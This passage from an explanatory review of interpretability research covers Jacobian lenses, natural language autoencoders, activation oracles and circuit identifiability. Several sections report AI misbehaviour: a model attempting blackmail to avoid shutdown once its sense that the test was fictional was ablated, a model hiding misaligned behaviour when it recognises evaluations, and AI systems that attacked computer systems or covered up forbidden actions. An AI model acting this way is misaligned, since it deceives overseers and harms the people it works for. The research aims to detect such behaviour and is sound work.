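Each piece measures how far the activation points along v and outputs that amount along u. If an activation is perpendicular to v, the piece has no effect and could be removed. An MLP's neurons already divide its output matrix this way, with one piece per neuron, but this method searches for the best division through training. The division can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and the method also works for attention.

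The pieces, plus a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. Few of them should be necessary for any one input. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training pushes those estimates down as long as removing the pieces estimated to be unnecessary barely changes the output.

The difficult part of that test is choosing what to remove. Suppose a decomposition contains one piece that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" and another that subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so both look unnecessary, although together they are an artefact of the method. Removing only one changes the logit by 5. The pieces should therefore be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method, VPD, searches for the most damaging ones and trains against those.

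Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting. Some pieces in the attention layers had a recognisable function spread over several heads. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons, and the change had the intended effect. This is a demanding test because it requires knowing what the weights do.

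Linsefors, who worked on VPD, points out that it found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more pieces than neurons. However, the model it was applied to is very small, with less than a hundredth of Llama-3.1-8B's weights. *Interpreting language model parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but it still needs to be tested on them.

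### Measuring responses to shifted data

Chemists learn about a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, apply the same idea to language models. They ask how each attention head would respond if the training text contained slightly more of one particular token y after one particular text x. Retraining the model for every such change would be impractical, so they sample many slightly altered copies of its weights, all close to the originals, and calculate the susceptibility

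χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is a measurement of the head in each copy, ℓ is the copy's loss on that token, and L is its average loss on all text. If copies with a high φ tend to do unusually badly on a certain closing bracket, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. If φ is uncorrelated with ℓ − L for that bracket, the susceptibility is zero.

Each token in context gets one such number per head, and these numbers form a vector. Two tokens should have close vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned the pattern behind them. Gordon and colleagues calculated 780,000 vectors for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and found 510 clusters they could interpret.

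The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis, and decimal points are separate from full stops. One cluster contains words such as "thus" and "therefore".

Half of the clusters matched a feature in SAEs trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. Because the two methods work very differently, a match is better evidence of real structure than agreement between two SAEs. The other half is harder to interpret, because the SAEs may have missed those patterns or the two models may differ. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are probably not specific to one tiny model. The clusters show which predictions a model treats alike, such as predictions of multiplication signs, but not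 how the model makes them.

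## Can the contents of activations be put into words?

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features, and someone still has to work out what each one means. Other methods turn an activation into words directly. Lenses apply a fixed formula to get a ranked list of tokens. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles use a second language model to write a description.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

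Normally a model applies its unembedding matrix W only to the last residual-stream vector. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied it to earlier ones as well. This is the logit lens:

softmax(W norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step. If "Rome" tops the list halfway through the model, the model seems to have settled on its answer by then.

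The logit lens assumes that all layers store information in the directions that W reads. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and W takes the logit of "Rome" from the second. A middle layer stores "Rome" in the first, and later layers add 0.8 times the first number to the second. For the activation (2, 0), the logit lens gives "Rome" a logit of 0, although the model's final logit is 1.6.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In the example its rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by (2, 0) gives (2, 1.6), which contains the right score. In a real model the Jacobian is different for every text, so the researchers use an average:

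J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions in order to find what *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes as information that the model "does not output but could output if asked". The lens is then softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from the effects it has in one particular prompt. In a prompt about counting legs, pushing an activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, so the Jacobian for that prompt alone would link the spider direction with "8". But if the push raises the logit of "8" by 3 in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect on it in the others, it adds only 0.003 to the average. The same push should make the word "spider" a little more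 likely in most texts, so that effect remains after averaging.

The tuned lens, an older alternative to the Jacobian lens, learns a map for each layer by matching the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. The Jacobian lens more often finds the intermediate steps. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it gives "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it gives 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in Claude Opus 4.5.

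### A small part of the activation

Each row of WJ_ℓ, called a J-lens vector, is a direction for one token. Murphy and Brostow used a rotation to match these vectors between models.

Gemma 2 2B would have 256,000 J-lens vectors in 2,304 dimensions, so weighted sums of them could produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" more narrowly, as all positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. Despite its name, this set is not a subspace; if only one vector were allowed at a time, it would be a set of rays from the origin. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the middle layers and account for no more than 10% of the variance in activations.

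To test whether this part matters, the researchers swapped an activation's values along two J-lens vectors and left the rest unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the "spider" vector didn't work just because it contained some of "8".

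They also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations, and found that only 6–7% of these vectors' variance lay in the J-space. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's vector for that of a substitute brought the substitute into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

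That comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the researchers gave both parts the same length, which made the J-space part about four times its natural length. The lens also selects directions for their effect on words, so the J-space part's advantage in naming things is partly built in. The results for questions that require an intermediate step are more informative. On those, the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of its effect passes through the J-space.

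Some tasks don't depend on the representations that the lens reads. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The character count that Claude uses to break lines behaves similarly. When the model only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it.

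To suppress the J-space more broadly, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, sparing tokens the model was about to output. With the strongest version of this ablation:

- accuracy on questions with a middle step fell to nearly zero
- translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5
- multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected

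Mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The lens can also detect assessments that a model does not state in its output. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 when the researchers removed the vectors for such words.

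Gurnee and colleagues describe several limitations of the lens. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some lists make no sense, and nearly all lists from the first third of the layers are noise. The problem could lie in the lens or reflect how the model works. A harmful habit that has become automatic might never enter the J-space.

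Outsiders have begun to reproduce the method. *JLence*, a software project, reimplements the lens from its description for four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, on a single Mac. Three checks of the calculation match exactly, and a fourth, against the measured effects of small changes, agrees to within about 1–2%. *J-Space*, an explanation on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example on an open model. The numerical checks confirm that the lens can be computed as described, but not that models have a workspace.

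### The comparison with a conscious workspace

In the global workspace theory of consciousness, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, largely agree. They developed the neuronal version of the theory, so their judgement of the parallels is well informed. It is not fully independent, because they corresponded with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during Gurnee and colleagues' study, and some of the study's experiments respond to their questions.

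Gurnee and colleagues also looked for "ignition". In the brain, this means that a faint stimulus either enters the workspace or does not, with little in between. They blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as they changed the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other.

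People can hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than the 25 active J-lens vectors. But many of these vectors belong to one idea. After the model read "shark", for example, the lens also gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

A third experiment adapted a test of conscious control. The model read about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country they suggested or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

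Dehaene and Naccache also note that the J-space, unlike the brain, has no neurons of its own, and that information passes through the layers once per token, whereas activity in the brain circulates. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to dissolve once science explains the functions. This is a philosophical view that the experiments do not test.

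### Natural language autoencoders

A list of tokens cannot express "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to produce such descriptions. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and the other, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the activation is encoded as text instead of feature values.

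The verbaliser and the reconstructor both began as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding. At first it wrote nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a model would be attending to at the end of each, then trained both networks on these descriptions. The verbaliser was then trained by reinforcement learning to write descriptions from which the reconstructor could closely rebuild the original activation, while the reconstructor was trained by ordinary regression.

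The reconstructions had an R² of 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance could matter, given how much depends on the 10% in the J-space.

This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. To check the final versions, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them or translated them into French before reconstruction. R² dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

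The descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. These tests compare stages of training, and a model that read only the original text would probably do well on them too.

The best-known error is invented detail. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such false claims stayed about as frequent throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a poor way to check a single claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that a description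 that is implausible given the text could still be correct about the computation, which makes errors of that kind hard to count.

The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. These mentions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

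The reconstructor could also turn an edit to a description into a steering vector. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with its carrots and its rhyme, made the model's line end in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so its effect is harder to explain as merely promoting a word.

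The method takes a lot of compute, which limits its use. Training a pair for Gemma 3 27B took 16 specialised processors a day and a half, not counting the first stage, and a long transcript has too many tokens to describe every one.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The approach grew out of work in 2024 called LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, after an early layer, added an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each one:

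h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle then learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the activations.

The oracles were tested on models trained to keep a secret. In one game, a model gives hints about a word that it never says and that is not in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For models that follow hidden instructions written in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles were not trained on activations from models with this extra training.

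Later work has made oracles broader but not dependable. The method in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds the oracle activations from every layer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a finding that about half of some oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. It also cites a partial remedy, which is to ask several times and keep only answers that agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle does not put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the concept is absent.

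### Reading or guessing?

A description may be correct because the describing model guessed it from the text. Suppose we give the model activations from a passage about the Colosseum and ask which country the landmark is in. The model could work out that the passage mentions the Colosseum and supply "Italy" from its own knowledge, even if the activations contained nothing about Italy.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for a copy of the model that has had no extra training, and the copy continues the text. LIT is the original LatentQA training method and the forerunner of activation oracles. On six kinds of factual question about Llama's activations, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also got 64%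 when it read the original text instead of the activations. The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so those questions can't show whether a method is reading the model's knowledge or recovering its input.

They next trained the target model on facts about invented people, which the describing model had not seen. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

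| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical names for their countries | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Same facts, shuffled between people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when the name gave the country away. In the reverse test, the describing model knew the invented facts and the target did not, and LIT still got 12–45% right, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing among them would score at least 10%, which makes this result weaker evidence against LIT. The zeros in the last row may have occurred because the activations contained little about the facts in an accessible form, since linear probes got only 18–38% in a later version of the test.

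The secret words used by Karvonen and colleagues are a better test, because the prompt does not reveal them. The researchers also report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that were absent from the text and had been added to a model by further training. Broader training therefore seems to help with the kind of question that LIT failed, though with a success rate of 21%, many of the answers could be guesses.

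To test natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector for "being tested" to Opus 4.6's activations during six evaluations. The autoencoders' descriptions then mentioned evaluation more often, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect, even on knowledge tests where the model never wrote that it was being tested. This shows that the descriptions respond to changes in the activations, but not how accurately they describe unmodified ones.

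Another of their results is open to Li and colleagues' objection. AI agents used the descriptions to investigate a model trained on false documents about an Oxford study, and some descriptions named the study. The verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so it could have produced the name from its own weights rather than from the activation. Such descriptions are still useful to an auditor looking for what a model has learned, but they are weak evidence that a particular activation contained the name.

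The Jacobian lens has no second model that could guess, but words can appear in it just because they are associated with the text. Gurnee and colleagues controlled for this by placing different questions before the same passage. "Adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions when the model had to name the next word's part of speech, but never when it had to predict the word itself, even though the model correctly predicted an adjective.

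### Asking the model itself

A model can also describe its own activations. In 2025 Lindsey added the vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models, told the models that a thought might have been injected, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In successful trials it said it noticed a thought before naming the concept, so it had not inferred the injection from an odd word in its own answer.

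Later that year, Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% with the open Llama-3.1-8B, but performance collapsed when they made the test multiple choice or reworded the question about whether anything had been injected. The model was better at judging an injection's strength, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for the source of these reports. Without injecting anything, they started Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been among the top words in the lens while the model read the prompt. When they injected the "lightning" vector during the prompt, the model named lightning instead, but only at the point where it was due to name a thought.

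The model named the injected concept in 54% of trials. This rate fell to 9% when the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best carry J-lens vectors between positions, but it did not fall when they switched off random heads. The 54% is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the answer in this experiment was already at the point of naming a thought, so the model did not first have to detect one.

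A model that can name an injected concept may still be unable to explain how the model itself works. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer, and they compare this with the explanations people invent for their own behavior. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes a study in which a model's written confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct, although a linear probe could predict this.

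Reports of experience are even harder to check. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors while Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness, the model wrote fluently but in a much more mechanical style. The same happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general.

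## Does the evidence ever single out one explanation?

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate every activation and the result of any intervention. An explanation describes the same computation much more briefly, and several explanations may fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence. Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, showing that if two models produce identical outputs, their last vectors are the same up to a linear map. For a single model, researchers can completely settle whether the evidence singles out one explanation only when the network is tiny.

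### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute exclusive-or. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Each of its 18 connections can be kept or removed, which gives 262,144 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

One common way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behavior and then work out what each part does. In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed exclusive-or perfectly by itself. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 complete sets of matching gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

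In the small network for film reviews, the first neuron can be interpreted as either of two logic gates. Its value is 0 for "good", 1 for "not good" and "bad", and 2 for "not bad". If both 1 and 2 count as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 does, it computes AND. Only the OR interpretation works in this network, because the second neuron also computes AND, and two copies of AND can't be combined into exclusive-or. With more neurons, more of these interpretations remain possible.

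The other common approach starts with an algorithm and searches for it in the network. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could separately detect "first but not second" and "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, the swaps used in causal abstraction. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This is more troubling than the number of circuits, because interchange interventions test the intermediate steps as well as the output.

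Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit-based explanations was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behavior to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that fewer explanations fit richer behavior. Some of the explanations may also be true at the same time. The researchers count the same algorithm in different neurons as a competing explanation, but a network could contain two copies of it.

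### When another experiment settles it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper with the same lead author, describes a case where the evidence does single out one explanation. Meloux and colleagues imagine a network that copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. They consider three candidate circuits, each of which ignores any neuron it leaves out.

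| Experiment | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual test of a circuit covers only the first two rows, where all three candidates match the network. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the correct one and leaves the other two tied. The interventions in the last two rows rule out every candidate except the circuit with both neurons.

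More experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which experiments to run because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts.

### One language model, thousands of circuits

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can check whether different methods find the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests this on the smallest GPT-2, using the standard task of completing a sentence with the right name, as in the earlier example of Juana, Kristi and the mango. A circuit here is a subset of the 32,491 possible connections between the model's components.

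To find one, software estimates how much each connection matters and keeps the most important. An analyst has to make several choices along the way, and Mahale varied seven of them:

- the quantity that the software uses to judge whether a connection matters
- what replaces the signal from a removed connection
- how to write the corrupted prompts that supply some of the replacements
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
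- the score a circuit has to reach, which determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that reached the required score.

In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. The overlap was low partly because the circuits varied in size. A third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so 18% of pairs had one of each. The circuits in such a pair would overlap by only 0.1% even if the larger contained all of the smaller.

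Mahale also wrote a program that turns each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behavior to many components in early layers (41% of circuits), and the second most common attributed it to a few components in late layers (28%). Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

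The fairest comparison is between circuits of the same size, leaving size out of the statement about each one. Statements about the layers conflicted in 27% of these pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where GPT-2 does this task, but two competent analysts could still easily contradict each other.

Circuits with different connections might nevertheless do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found in an earlier study. In that case they should get the same sentences right and wrong. Mahale tested this with Cohen's kappa:

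κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of sentences on which two circuits agree and c is the share expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of sentences, so an agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

This does not mean that GPT-2 has thousands of equally good explanations. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than picking one of the two names at random, and two circuits performing at chance will be right on different sentences. Over half of the circuits had passed on comprehensiveness, a metric that usually measures how much removing a circuit hurts performance. A circuit can pass such a test without being able to do the task alone. But the largest circuits were about 95% accurate, and their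 few errors also fell on different sentences.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that the search procedure is unreliable than that GPT-2's mechanism is ambiguous. It covers one model and one task, and Mahale plans to repeat it with Pythia-160m.

### Random networks as a control

An analysis can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain, as with the dead salmon in the MRI scanner. Meloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on B networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies of the model with random weights. If the trained model's score is T, then

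p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

They applied this test to three probes. The first predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. It beat guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes on random copies can do well because even an average of random word vectors can reveal whether a review contains words like "awful".

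The second probe identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Training therefore shapes how those layers represent places, but the embeddings already contain a good part of the location information.

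A control with fully random weights tests whether training matters at all, while one with random layers above trained embeddings tests whether the layers add anything. Neither would help us choose between neurons A and B in the example above, because both neurons would beat a random network.

Meloux and colleagues therefore suggest treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the model an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

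L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If even the best explanation has a large error, the researchers have considered the wrong kinds. If several tie for the smallest error, they should report all of them. They should also give error bars that show how much the result changes with different prompts, seeds or settings. For example, a list of features from one sparse autoencoder is an estimate with a lot of uncertainty, because another training run may find quite different features.

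### Testing a claim about a circuit

Statisticians have reached similar conclusions. Maleki and colleagues note that many interpretability findings rest on a few examples, which makes it easy to choose favourable ones. They suggest measuring the "variance explained" by a circuit, like R² in a regression, and correcting for the number of hypotheses tested when researchers screen thousands of neurons. They also suggest finding circuits automatically with statistical methods that infer a network of influences from data.

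They do not work out a test in detail, but we can build one by combining their suggestions with the random controls. Suppose a researcher claims that a set of 200 neurons determines whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with "has" or "have". The results below are made up.

1. **Fix the test in advance.** The researcher chooses new sentences, a way of switching off the other neurons, and a score. The score could be the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb.
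2. **Calculate the variance explained.** If the model's score on sentence i is mᵢ, the circuit's is cᵢ and the model's average is m̄, then R² = 1 − Σ(mᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ(mᵢ − m̄)². This is stricter than comparing averages. If the model scores 2, 4 and 6 on three sentences and the circuit scores 6, 4 and 2, the averages match perfectly but R² is −3.
3. **Compare with controls.** The researcher tests 999 random sets of 200 neurons from the same layers. If four of them do at least as well as the circuit, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This control is rather easy to beat, because the researcher picked the circuit for its large effect, so it would be better to repeat the whole search on randomised copies of the model too.
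4. **Correct for other attempts.** If this was one of 50 circuits the researcher tried, a simple correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.001, and the claim fails. The problem is much worse for single neurons. If none of Llama's 459,000 MLP neurons had any effect, testing each at the 0.05 level would still produce about 23,000 false discoveries.
5. **Add error bars.** The researcher draws many new samples from the test sentences, with repeats allowed, and recalculates R² for each.
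6. **Look for rivals.** The researcher repeats the search with other reasonable settings and reports every circuit that passes. If two circuits predict different results for some intervention, that is the next experiment to run.

The first five steps can show that a claim is wrong or uncertain. Only the last step tests whether the claim is the only explanation, and it may miss alternatives nobody thought to look for.

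### Is there a true explanation to find?

Realists believe that a network implements a particular algorithm and that better evidence will reveal it. Cammarata leans this way, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are its "legible building blocks", so researchers can study them directly. The example with neurons A and B partly supports realism, because the network does have two pathways and the right experiment reveals them. Without rejecting realism, Meloux and colleagues point out that it needs identifiability, because otherwise the evidence cannot show which algorithm is the true one.

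Better evidence will not settle every dispute. Suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and reading it as OR or as AND fits the rest of the network equally well. We already know everything the neuron does, so the choice is only about how to simplify it. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

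Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. This sensibly eliminates explanations with unnecessary parts, but it cannot always leave only one. Swapping A and B leaves the example network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two neurons alike must rank them equally. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. A simple explanation can also be false. Moving around a circle would be a simpler way to add months, but Llama adds in base 10 and converts the result.

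Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. If two circuits both predict a model's outputs, either is adequate for prediction. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search on these grounds, arguing that its results let researchers predict and control a model even if those results misdescribe the mechanism.

I think this is right for a fixed purpose, but the purpose can change. The circuit with only neuron A predicts the network's outputs perfectly, but someone who used it to switch the behavior off by deleting A would fail, because B would produce the same output. Practical tests of usefulness also need controls, because a method can do well by chance or because the test is easy enough for a random network.

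### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved towards the pragmatic view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

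They give several reasons. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, their own and others'. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behavior that matters most today, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools. Models have also begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising that they are being tested. The technical obstacles they list include superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers remove, so the problem of neurons A and B also arises in real models.

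Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that a partial understanding can be enough. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behavior in 0% of cases, but only because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

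The example still depends on having the right explanation of what the vector did. For the 8% to show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, the vector must have removed that suspicion without disturbing the model in some other way. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of such work.

The team describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and does not say that it is useless or should stop. Some readers thought the change went too far. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another reader replied that the great majority of progress comes from small steps.

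Anthropic's team described its own change a year later. Lindsey cites the growing amount of reasoning that models do not write down, as well as incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers need to find out why these incidents happened, explain them to the public, and catch such behavior during training and use. Lindsey also mentions new research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction, so the team has not given up on understanding models in general.
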